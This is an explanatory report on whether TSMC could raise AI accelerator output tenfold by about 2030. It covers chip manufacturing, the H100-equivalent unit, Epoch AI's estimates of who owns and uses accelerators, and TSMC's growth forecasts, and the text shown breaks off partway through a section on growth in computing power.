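# Scaling TSMC's production of AI accelerators tenfold, and whether hyperscaler consolidation would change the requirement

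## How AI accelerators are made and counted

An AI accelerator is a chip designed to perform huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, as modern artificial intelligence requires. The best-known families are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Developers use them to train AI models and then to run the trained models for users, which is called inference. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates almost all of the leading accelerators. It is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication.

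Accelerators cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), demand continues to outstrip supply. This explains the interest in raising output to ten times today's level by about 2030. This report examines whether TSMC and its suppliers could reach that target, and whether the world would need that many accelerators if fewer, larger companies owned them. Both questions require counting accelerators, which analysts do by silicon wafers, finished chips or computing power. These counts can grow at quite different rates in the same year because each belongs to a different point in the production chain.

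### From order to data centre

Production starts with a designer, such as Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon, which draws up the chip and commits in advance to buy manufacturing from TSMC and memory from a memory maker. Some designers work through a partner. Google, for example, pays Broadcom, another chip company, for its TPUs.

TSMC then makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. It builds circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across, using one of its leading-edge nodes. A node is a generation of manufacturing process, and newer nodes are labelled with smaller numbers of nanometres. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use TSMC's 4N and 4NP processes, which Epoch AI groups with the 5 nm family, while AMD's MI350 and Google's TPUv7 use 3 nm. TSMC cuts each finished wafer into dies. Some have defects, and the fraction that work is called the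 yield.

Meanwhile, one of three memory makers, SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, produces the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a stack of memory chips with vertical connections through it. It sits right beside the logic die and supplies data far faster than ordinary memory on a circuit board.

TSMC joins logic dies and HBM stacks using a process called CoWoS, short for Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate. It places them side by side on an interposer, a wafer-sized layer of fine wiring. It then cuts that wafer into separate units and mounts each on a substrate, the base that connects it to a circuit board. The result is a package, which is what most people mean by one accelerator. Mistakes at this stage are expensive because the good logic dies and memory in a package are lost if it fails its tests.

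Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packages them roughly 8 weeks before. The designer must also obtain the HBM at least 8 weeks before shipment, because it has to be on hand when packaging begins. An accelerator that shipped on 31 December 2025 would have used logic capacity in about the second week of September and packaging capacity in early November. These lags vary, and Epoch's model treats them as ranges. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a companion set of quarterly estimates, assumes a 12-week lag for logic instead of 16. The choice of lag can shift output between neighbouring quarters but makes less difference to a whole year.

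The market is growing so fast that the lags noticeably affect estimates of supply. Micron valued the world's HBM market at $35 billion in 2025, but the HBM that could have gone into accelerators shipped that year dates from about November 2024 to November 2025, and Epoch AI values it at $31.6 billion, about a tenth less. The lags also leave many chips unfinished at any moment. Epoch AI gives the example of Blackwell GPUs in progress at the end of September 2025, which had already used logic wafers but no packaging or HBM. Nvidia and AMD carry such unfinished chips on their own balance sheets, along with raw materials and unsold stock. Google's and Amazon's equivalent stock is harder to see because their manufacturing partners hold it for them.

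A chip takes sixteen weeks to pass through existing factories. A tenfold increase in production depends mainly on building more factories, which takes far longer.

After testing, a server maker mounts the packages on boards with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* describes Nvidia's NVL72 design, which links 72 accelerators in a single rack. The racks then go into a data centre, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates needs roughly twice as much electrical power as the accelerators' own rated maximum. Delivered chips can therefore sit unused while they wait for a building or a power connection.

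The owner of that data centre is often a hyperscaler, a company with very large data centres of its own: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Oracle. The user may be a different company, because a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, can either own its chips or rent them from a hyperscaler. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore describes separate data sets for how much computing power exists, who owns it and who uses it. Some companies have more than one role. Google designs accelerators, owns data centres and trains frontier models. OpenAI, a frontier developer, has co-developed a chip with Broadcom, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU*.

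### The H100-equivalent

Adding up accelerators one by one would give a poor measure of computing power, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. The usual remedy is to convert every chip into a common unit. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), after the Nvidia GPU that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ an H100's peak dense 8-bit operations per second)

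"Dense" means the figure excludes the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros. "8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many dense 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

Epoch chose 8-bit numbers because developers now use them widely for inference, and the major laboratories also use them for training. It argues that another precision would usually give similar ratios, since halving the number of bits tends to double a chip's peak speed. But SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, points out that the TPUv7, for example, has no native 4-bit arithmetic, so Nvidia's newer GPUs keep a lead when developers run models at 4 bits and accept some loss of quality. Counts in H100e don't include that lead because they are based on 8-bit performance.

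### What the unit leaves out

The larger problem is that H100e is calculated from specification sheets. Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy but says operations per second is still the most useful single figure. H100e omits at least three things that affect how much work an accelerator does.

A chip with more and faster high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can serve more users than another chip with the same rated speed. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory. If the memory is slow, the arithmetic units sit idle. Operators reduce this idle time by processing many requests together, so that they share each fetch, but each request also takes up memory of its own.

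AI accelerators also need fast networking. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so the chips that share a model must constantly exchange results, and a slow link delays all of them.

Utilisation is the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice. Even well-tuned workloads commonly reach only a third to a half of the peak, and the result depends heavily on how the operator runs the machine. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites test results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, it produced 48,929 tokens per second, or about 32 for each user. With five, it produced 804 per second, or about 161 for each user. Total output therefore differed sixtyfold on the same class of hardware, but an operator whose customers need fast responses cannot simply maximise total output. Nexithon also describes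 a trial by the cloud company Nebius and WEKA, which sells data storage and so has an interest in the result. In that trial, a shared storage tier for earlier context raised a server's output per GPU-hour 3.7 times. The server's H100e count did not change, because it held eight GPUs throughout.

In November 2026 Epoch AI published an alternative measure for inference, the Inference Performance Index. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Jason Li, 2026) adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison of operations per second. The index estimates how much of a fixed workload each chip could serve, in units of the GB300, a GPU from Nvidia's later Blackwell Ultra generation.

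The index gives sharply different results from H100e. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100 but roughly 25 times its capacity on agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task in many steps and has to keep a great deal of earlier text available. Networking accounts for some of the gap. GB300s in groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per GPU of B300s in groups of eight, although both use the same generation of silicon. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) applied the index to chip sales and found that agentic inference capacity had grown 4.6-fold over the year, while computing power in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold. The average H100e could therefore handle about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year before.

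The index is a better guide than H100e to how many AI agents the world's chips can run, and it suggests that H100e considerably understates recent growth. But the index's figures are modelled estimates for particular workloads. A ratio of 25 on long agentic tasks may not hold for short questions, and there is no reason to apply it to training, which makes different demands on memory and networks. Direct measurement offers a partial check. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) presents a benchmark that covers the GB300 NVL72, the H100 and AMD's MI355X, among others, though results from such benchmarks also depend on the model, the software and the number of simultaneous users. H100e remains the common unit for totals because it has a fixed definition that anyone can apply to any chip.

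### Stock and flow

The installed base is the stock of accelerators in service on a given date, while annual output is the flow of new ones made in a year. People often give one figure when the question is about the other. The installed base rises as new accelerators enter service and falls as old ones are retired.

Installed base at year's end = installed base at the start + chips newly installed − chips retired

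Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power, measured in H100e, tripled in 2025, and that the amount newly installed was 2.7 times that of 2024. About two thirds of the stock at the end of 2025 was therefore less than a year old. If the industry had repeated its 2025 additions in 2026, the stock would still have risen by two thirds, even with no growth in output. A tenfold increase is therefore much easier to reach in the total stock than in yearly additions, and TSMC's factories have to be sized for yearly output.

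Published totals fit these definitions only roughly. Epoch AI tries to count chips delivered and ready to install, some of which are not yet running. It does not subtract retired chips, reasoning that old chips are a small part of a fast-growing total. Most of its estimates for individual chips have a 90% interval spanning a factor of about two, and its figures are most certain for Nvidia and least certain for Amazon. Errors of that size could hide a 30% change but not a tenfold one.

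Capacity figures can also mislead because the industry usually quotes them as a monthly rate at the end of a year. At the end of 2025, TSMC could process 65,000 to 75,000 CoWoS wafers a month, or 780,000 to 900,000 a year. But by Epoch AI's estimate, only about 580,000 to 625,000 wafers were available for the accelerators shipped in 2025, because capacity was lower for most of the year and packaging happens before shipment. Anyone who compares the year-end rate in one year with actual output in another will find growth that did not occur.

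### Ten times what?

Four relations connect the usual units:

- Logic wafers = packages started × logic dies per package ÷ working dies per wafer
- CoWoS wafers = packages started ÷ packages per CoWoS wafer
- HBM = packages started × gigabytes of HBM per package
- H100e = packages that pass their tests × H100e per package

AI chips change every year or two, so the four totals don't rise together and "ten times" can mean different things. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100e. The average TPU shipped in the third quarter was therefore about a fifth more powerful than in the second.

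Such gains come partly from putting more silicon in each package. A GB300 has 2.5 times the rated speed of an H100, but it contains two large logic dies where the H100 has one, so the gain per die is only about 1.25 times. It also has 288 gigabytes of HBM to the H100's 80, which is more memory per unit of rated speed. Raising performance this way reduces the number of packages needed for a given number of H100e, but it saves much less on logic wafers and requires more HBM. Larger packages also take up more of each CoWoS wafer.

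In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production, according to Epoch AI. Making ten times as many CoWoS and logic wafers for accelerators would therefore require TSMC to expand its whole packaging operation to close to ten times its size, but its leading-edge logic output by a far smaller multiple, because most of that output went into phones, computers and other products.

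## How many accelerators exist, and who owns and uses them

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold AI accelerators with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. The equivalent of perhaps 12 to 16 million H100s was running. Five American companies owned about 71% of the total. The five AI developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of what was running, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, owned almost none of the chips they used.

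All these estimates come from Epoch AI, and they build on one another. *AI Chip Owners* divides an existing count of chips sold among the companies that bought them. The estimates of what Google's and Meta's AI laboratories use start from what their parent companies own. A mistake in the sales count can therefore carry over into the figures for owners and users.

### From 4 million to 20 million

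In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips alone could perform a combined total of about 3.9 × 10²¹ operations per second at the end of 2024. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the total was equivalent to roughly 4 million H100s. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, provided 77% of that total.

A year later, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold more than 15 million H100e in total. At full load the chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the release to 8 January 2026, but the estimate included Nvidia sales only up to late October 2025. Epoch later added the missing weeks and revised several of its models,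 which brought the total sold by the end of 2025 to about 20 million H100e.

The rise from 4 million to 20 million overstates a year's growth because the first figure covered only one designer. According to quarterly data that Epoch AI compiled in January 2026, all five designers together had sold about 7 million H100e by the end of 2024, of which Nvidia sold about 4.7 million.

The table below splits the end-of-2025 total by designer. The Nvidia and Google figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The others are sums or conversions of Epoch's estimates for each chip.

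| Designer | H100e sold by the end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Over 13 million | Reported revenue, checked against Nvidia's own unit totals |
| Google (TPU) | About 3.7 million | Broadcom's revenue and a model of what each chip costs |
| AMD | About 1 million by September | Partly reported revenue and analysts' prices |
| Amazon (Trainium2) | About 0.9 million | Amazon's statement that it had 1.4 million of the chips |
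| Huawei | About 0.7 million | Analysts' estimates of shipments |

Epoch has since added Cambricon, a Chinese designer that sold about 110,000 accelerators in 2025, each with roughly a quarter of an H100's computing power. Epoch still leaves out several other designers, which it thinks supply less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Meta, for example, has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, but most are probably older versions with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 accelerators in 2025, each about equal to an H100 on paper, but probably missed that target.

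The figure of 20 million is now almost a year out of date. Li found that computing power, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that year ended around September 2026, the 16 million H100e sold by September 2025 would have grown to roughly 40 million. This is an extrapolation, not a count of chips, so the end of 2025 remains the better baseline for anything that needs a breakdown by owner or user.

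### Estimating sales from revenue

Nvidia does not publish the number of accelerators it sells each quarter, but it does publish its revenue from AI computing hardware. Epoch AI uses this to estimate the number of chips:

Chips of one model sold = computing revenue × that model's share of revenue ÷ its average price

The revenue shares come mostly from what Nvidia tells investors about its product mix, and the prices come from press reports and analysts. For example, about $23 billion of B300 sales in the third quarter of 2025, at about $43,000 each, works out to 541,000 chips. Each B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the B300 alone added nearly 1.4 million H100e that quarter.

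Prices are a weak point in this calculation. Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, so its revenue per chip can be higher than the price of the chip alone. Large customers also get discounts that neither side publishes. Epoch allows for this uncertainty by giving each price a range, then running the model many times with values drawn at random from those ranges.

Epoch's estimates can be checked against a public statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China up to October 2025. Huang counted the two dies in each Blackwell package separately, so his 6 million equals 3 million GPUs by the usual count. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers, which is close, and 2.54 million Blackwells, which is about 15% low.

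The Blackwell error matters more because each Blackwell counts for much more than each Hopper. Substituting Huang's figures would add about 1.2 million H100e of Blackwells and remove 0.3 million of Hoppers, raising Nvidia's total at that time by nearly 1 million H100e, or about 8%. But Huang's numbers were round, and some of the Blackwells may have been slower versions than Epoch assumes.

Estimating the number of Google's TPUs takes more steps because Google doesn't publish how many there are or what it pays for them. Broadcom, which supplies them, reported about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. About 65% of this came from custom accelerators, and Google probably accounted for around $12 billion. Epoch estimates the price per chip by adding Broadcom's profit margin, perhaps 60%, to the likely cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and testing. This gives a manufacturing cost of about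 $5,000 and a price of about $12,000 for the TPUv7. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same spending.

Small changes to these assumptions can change the result a lot. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its view of how quickly Google switches from one TPU generation to the next. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but its estimate of their total computing power rose by 36%, because it now counted more of them as recent models.

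### The least certain designers

Epoch AI trusts its Amazon figures least, and its Trainium2 estimate shows why. Amazon had not published a total until early 2026, so Epoch estimated about 2.5 million chips from the size of the data centres that Amazon was building for Anthropic. In a note in its January data, Epoch said it was relatively confident that the number was above 2 million. In February 2026 Amazon said it had 1.4 million, and Epoch cut its estimate to match in March. Epoch's model still leaves out Trainium3, which went on general release in December 2025, for lack of evidence on volumes.

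The Huawei figures depend entirely on outside analysts, who disagree. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, while the US Commerce Department said 200,000. Epoch AI favors SemiAnalysis's much more detailed work and suggests that the government's figure might cover only chips made entirely within China. AMD reports accelerator revenue together with revenue from ordinary server processors, so Epoch has to guess the split for most quarters.

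The intervals reflect these differences. For Nvidia's B300 in the third quarter of 2025, the 90% interval was 461,000 to 638,000 chips. For AMD's MI325X in the same quarter, it was 8,000 to 36,000, so the upper bound was more than four times the lower. The chips with the widest intervals in relative terms tend to have little effect on the world total. The MI325X added only about 26,000 H100e, while the B300 added nearly 1.4 million.

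An interval of this kind covers uncertainty in the model's inputs but not mistakes in the model itself. The revisions of early 2026 give a better idea of how large those mistakes can be. The TPU revision added around 0.8 million H100e, and the Trainium2 revision removed about 0.7 million. In April, Epoch AI also found that it had double-counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips in its ownership data, which inflated the ownership total by about 1 million H100e. Each error was around 5% of the world's stock or less, and they were not all in the same direction. The total of 20 million is therefore much more reliable than the figure for any single designer apart from Nvidia.

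### Retired chips

Epoch AI estimates that a typical chip lasts three to six years. Its totals still include retired chips, but these make little difference now. Nvidia and Google sold about 1.6 million H100e in 2022 and 2023, according to Epoch's data. If owners had scrapped all of it by the end of 2025, the total would have been only 8% lower.

Retirement would matter much more if sales stopped growing, because chips reaching the end of their lives would then be a larger share of the stock. A forecast for 2030 should therefore subtract retired chips, though a count for 2025 can skip this step.

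### Sold and running

The sales figures mostly count a chip when its designer books the revenue. Epoch AI explains that this happens on delivery to the designer's immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The total excludes chips that Nvidia has made but not yet sold.

There is little direct evidence on how long a chip then takes to enter service. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to start earning income from hardware after delivery. By late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. These figures start at delivery, so they exclude the time a chip spends at the server assembler.

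Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how many chips are running from sales figures, assuming that the accelerators in service on a given date are those sold by some earlier date.

- With no delay, about 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025.
- With a delay of three months, the figure is the total sold by the end of September, about 16 million.
- With a delay of six months, it is the total sold by the end of June, about 12 million.

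Each extra quarter of delay lowers the estimate by about 4 million H100e, because designers were selling about that many each quarter. In its later work, Epoch AI uses a delay of half a quarter to two quarters, with one quarter as the middle value, so 16 million H100e is the best single estimate.

Assuming a uniform delay can make the running total too low. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two thirds of chips wait a year for installation and the rest start running immediately, so the typical delay is a year. Since sales roughly tripled the stock during 2025, applying a one-year delay to every chip would give a running total of less than 7 million H100e. The true total in this example would be about 11 million, because a third of the chips sold that year would already be in service.

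The delay also varies over time. In early 2025, overheating kept many owners of Nvidia's GB200 racks from using them for months. But long delays across the industry would eventually reduce sales, because companies will not keep buying chips they can't install. Nvidia's strong sales in late 2025 are therefore some evidence that most buyers were able to use their chips.

The right figure for estimating how much AI the world could run at the end of 2025 is 16 million accelerators, or 12 million to be cautious. The figure for factory output is 20 million, which counts every chip made, whether or not it had been switched on.

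### Who owns them

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Some reports give Epoch AI's earlier, lower estimate of about two thirds, up from around 60%. Double counting of Oracle's chips probably explains most of the gap. Removing 1 million H100e from a total of 21 million, without changing what the five companies own, raises a share of two thirds to 70%.

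Google is the largest owner, with about 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPUs made up almost 4 million of these, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Meta had about 2.3 million, mostly Nvidia GPUs with some from AMD. That leaves roughly 7 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together.

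Google and Amazon kept the TPUs and Trainium chips they designed, so those chips are easy to assign to an owner. Nvidia's are harder because it has many customers and rarely names them. For most of 2025, Nvidia said that large cloud companies provided about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI takes these companies to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and adding Meta brings the share to nearly 60%. Using analysts' estimates, it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% to Oracle.

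Capital spending offers a partial check on this division. Analysts had estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, the proportion of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen while Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch AI thought this implausible and raised the estimate to 13%. This check is less useful for Google and Amazon because both also spend heavily on data centres for their own chips, and Amazon spends a lot on warehouses.

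Hyperscalers own a larger share of the world's computing power than of Nvidia's chips, because they bought a little over half of what Nvidia sold and also own all the TPUs, all the Trainium chips and most of AMD's accelerators. Epoch's figures show their share of computing power rising from 63% to 71%, but the most recent Nvidia data do not suggest that smaller buyers are disappearing. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to hyperscalers, whose share fell to slightly over 50% even with Meta included.

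Chinese companies owned just over 5%, or about 1 million H100e, which is less than any one of the largest American hyperscalers owned. This excludes chips smuggled into China in violation of US export controls. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI judges that smuggling could not have come close to the millions of chips needed to match the American companies. It added a separate estimate of smuggled chips to its ownership data at the end of April 2026.

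Nearly a quarter of the world's computing power belongs to everyone else. The most important group is probably the neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest, with 850 megawatts of data centres in operation. Other owners include SpaceX, national laboratories, ordinary businesses that want their own hardware, and companies taking part in government-backed "sovereign AI" projects. These projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, although many of the chips went to neoclouds.

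Epoch AI counts a chip as owned by the company that controls it, even if outside investors own part of the data centre or a lender holds the chip as collateral. Chips that a company rents out still count as its own.

### Who uses them

Because renting is common, the list of accelerator users differs considerably from the list of owners. OpenAI rented most of its chips from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave in 2025, and Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google. Google owned far more chips than its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, could use, because it also rents chips to other companies and runs AI in its search and advertising businesses.

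In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates for the five developers it believed had the most computing power at the end of 2025. The estimates cover research, training and inference.

| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
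| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These numbers cover the chips available to each developer, some of which may be idle at times. The evidence is much better for some rows than for others.

The estimate for OpenAI is among the better ones. OpenAI said its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100 equivalents (H100e) using the mix of GPUs that Nvidia was selling as OpenAI's fleet grew. The mix matters because newer chips do more with the same electricity. An H100 server needs about 1,275 watts per GPU, while a GB200 rack needs about 1,833 watts per GPU, but each of its GPUs provides 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. As a check, Epoch also divided the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by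 typical rental prices, which gave a similar total of 1.64 million H100e.

The figure for Anthropic relies heavily on an estimate by its competitor OpenAI, which told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. OpenAI had an obvious interest in appearing well ahead. However, Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a bigger gap, though Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Trainium chips and TPUs. Two Amazon campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, probably gave Anthropic between 500,000 and 700,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips, and it also rented many Nvidia GPUs and TPUs. A total of about 1 million H100e or more therefore seems sound, but the exact figure is uncertain.

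Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind's computing power from the chips Google owns. It assumes that 69% of Google's roughly 5 million H100e, or 3.4 million, was running. Google has said that around half of its machine-learning capacity serves its cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half, mainly because businesses run Gemini there, and 57% of the other half. Together, that is 46% of the running chips, or 1.58 million H100e. The estimate depends most on these two guesses, and DeepMind's true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds. DeepMind quite possibly had more computing power than OpenAI.

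Meta raises the same difficulty. It uses large AI models to choose the posts and advertisements people see, which is a very profitable use of its chips. Epoch assumes that about half of Meta's running capacity went to Meta Superintelligence Labs, which develops its frontier models, but admits the evidence for this split is thin. SpaceXAI is much easier to estimate because most of its chips were at two sites near Memphis, Tennessee, whose size the company has described in some detail.

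The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably running. If chips took six months to install, the world total would fall to 12 million and Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running, so the five developers would have used about 47%. The OpenAI figure leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add as much as 25% to OpenAI's total. Including them could bring the five to about half if the delay was long. Epoch's conclusion that they used less than half is probably right, but the margin is small if chips take a long time to install.

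Nobody has published a full breakdown of the rest. Epoch AI suggests much of it goes to smaller language model developers and companies that run openly available models. Recommendation systems use a large amount, and so do models for images, audio, robotics and biology. OpenAI accounted for about 11% of the running total, or nearly 15% if only 12 million H100e were in service.

### Changes during 2026

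The shares of the two largest independent developers have probably risen since then. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 spending. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend around $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, close to its total for all of 2025. Both developers were adding capacity faster than the world as a whole in 2025.

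Some of this growth has come from companies renting existing chips from each other. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of SpaceX's two sites near Memphis, and part of the other, for $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100e. SpaceX owned around 1.4 million H100e by then, so its own laboratory kept roughly 1.1 million. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google, the world's largest owner of AI computing power, for $920 million a month from October 2026.

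The distinction between owners and renters may also become less clear. Broadcom and Google have decided to sell TPUs directly to outside companies, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of them in 2026. Chips that would once have counted as Google's would belong to Anthropic, even if they did the same work.

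## How fast output has grown, and what a tenfold increase means

Chip designers' cumulative sales roughly tripled in 2025, from about 7 million to about 20 million H100e, so they sold about 13 million H100e that year. A tenfold increase would mean making about 130 million H100e a year, more than six times the total sold by the end of 2025.

Common estimates of growth in AI chip production range from 30% to 60% a year. At 30%, a tenfold increase would take almost nine years, and at 60% about five. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing by about 150% a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes two and a half years. The figures differ partly because the lower ones mostly describe TSMC's revenue, while the highest describes computing power.

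### The origin of the 30% to 60% figure

The range closely matches the forecasts TSMC gives investors, which are probably the range's main source. TSMC publishes separate forecasts for its total revenue and its revenue from AI accelerators.

Total revenue gives the lower end. TSMC's revenue rose 35.9% in 2025, to $122 billion, and the company expected growth of close to 30% in 2026, according to its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It raised the 2026 forecast to slightly above 40% in July. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports a further increase to 44% in October.

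These numbers are a poor indicator for AI chips, because accelerators provided only a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025, compared with 29% from smartphone chips. If accelerator sales doubled in a year and nothing else changed, the company's revenue would rise by less than a fifth.

TSMC's forecast for accelerator revenue gives the upper end. During 2025 the company expected this revenue to grow by a mid-forties percentage each year. In October its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said growth was already "a little bit better than that", according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. In January 2026 TSMC raised the forecast to a mid-to-high-fifties percentage each year for the five years from 2024 to 2029.

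That revision raises the annual growth rate from 45% to 57%, which means revenue after five years would be 9.5 times its starting level instead of 6.4 times. TSMC is therefore forecasting a nearly tenfold increase in accelerator revenue between 2024 and 2029.

Even this forecast now looks too low. In July, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei declined to give a new number but called growth "stronger than what we said before". In October, Wei said the existing forecast "probably will be higher", according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026). Wei added that the forecast excludes server CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside accelerators and are also in rising demand.

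TSMC's total revenue is also growing faster than it forecast. In January, the company expected growth to approach 25% a year from 2024 to 2029, which would roughly triple its revenue. When Wei presented that figure, he warned analysts that "we used to be conservative, you know that." Growth of 35.9% in 2025 and 44% in 2026 would nearly double revenue in two years, and TSMC could then reach its 2029 figure by growing about 16% a year from 2027. It expects revenue in the last quarter of 2026 to be about 58% higher than a year earlier.

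Even a better revenue forecast would be an awkward measure of output, because revenue also depends on prices. Newer nodes are more expensive to build. TSMC says that each unit of 2 nm capacity requires substantially more investment than the same capacity at 3 nm. If the average wafer price rose by 10% a year, revenue growth of 57% would mean only about 43% more wafers. Revenue also doesn't measure how much computing power each wafer provides.

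### Growth in wafers

TSMC has published one figure that is closer to physical output. At a technology symposium in May 2026, it projected that demand for AI accelerator wafers would rise 11-fold from 2022 to 2026 (Lee 2026, *TSMC says global chip market to hit $1.5 trillion by 2030*). That is about 82% a year, compounded. At 80% a year, a tenfold increase takes 3.9 years.

Demand for these wafers has therefore already grown more than tenfold once, in about the time that remains before 2030, but from a very small base. According to the data in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, Nvidia sold about 215,000 A100s, the H100's predecessor, and only about 6,100 H100s in the third quarter of 2022, for a combined total of roughly 74,000 H100e. Three years later, Nvidia's B300 alone added nearly 1.4 million H100e in a quarter. Growing elevenfold from the 2022 level took far less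 factory space than growing tenfold from the 2026 level would.

The 11-fold figure also describes demand, which can exceed what TSMC makes. Wei told analysts in July that all of TSMC's customers are truthful about what they want, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because every customer is optimistic about its own sales. TSMC therefore judges demand for itself before it builds. Wei also said a shortage of packaging capacity was limiting customers' growth, so some of the wafers customers wanted in 2026 may not have become finished accelerators that year.

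Wafer demand has grown by 82% a year, while TSMC forecasts growth of only 57% a year in accelerator revenue, which should grow faster than wafer demand if wafer prices are rising. The different periods probably explain most of the gap. The wafer figure starts in 2022 and includes the boom that followed the release of ChatGPT, while the revenue forecast runs from 2024 to 2029. The revenue forecast is also cautious, as Wei has acknowledged. Neither figure is a direct count of the accelerator wafers that TSMC processes in a year.

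### Growth in computing power

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, which means it doubles about every nine months. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

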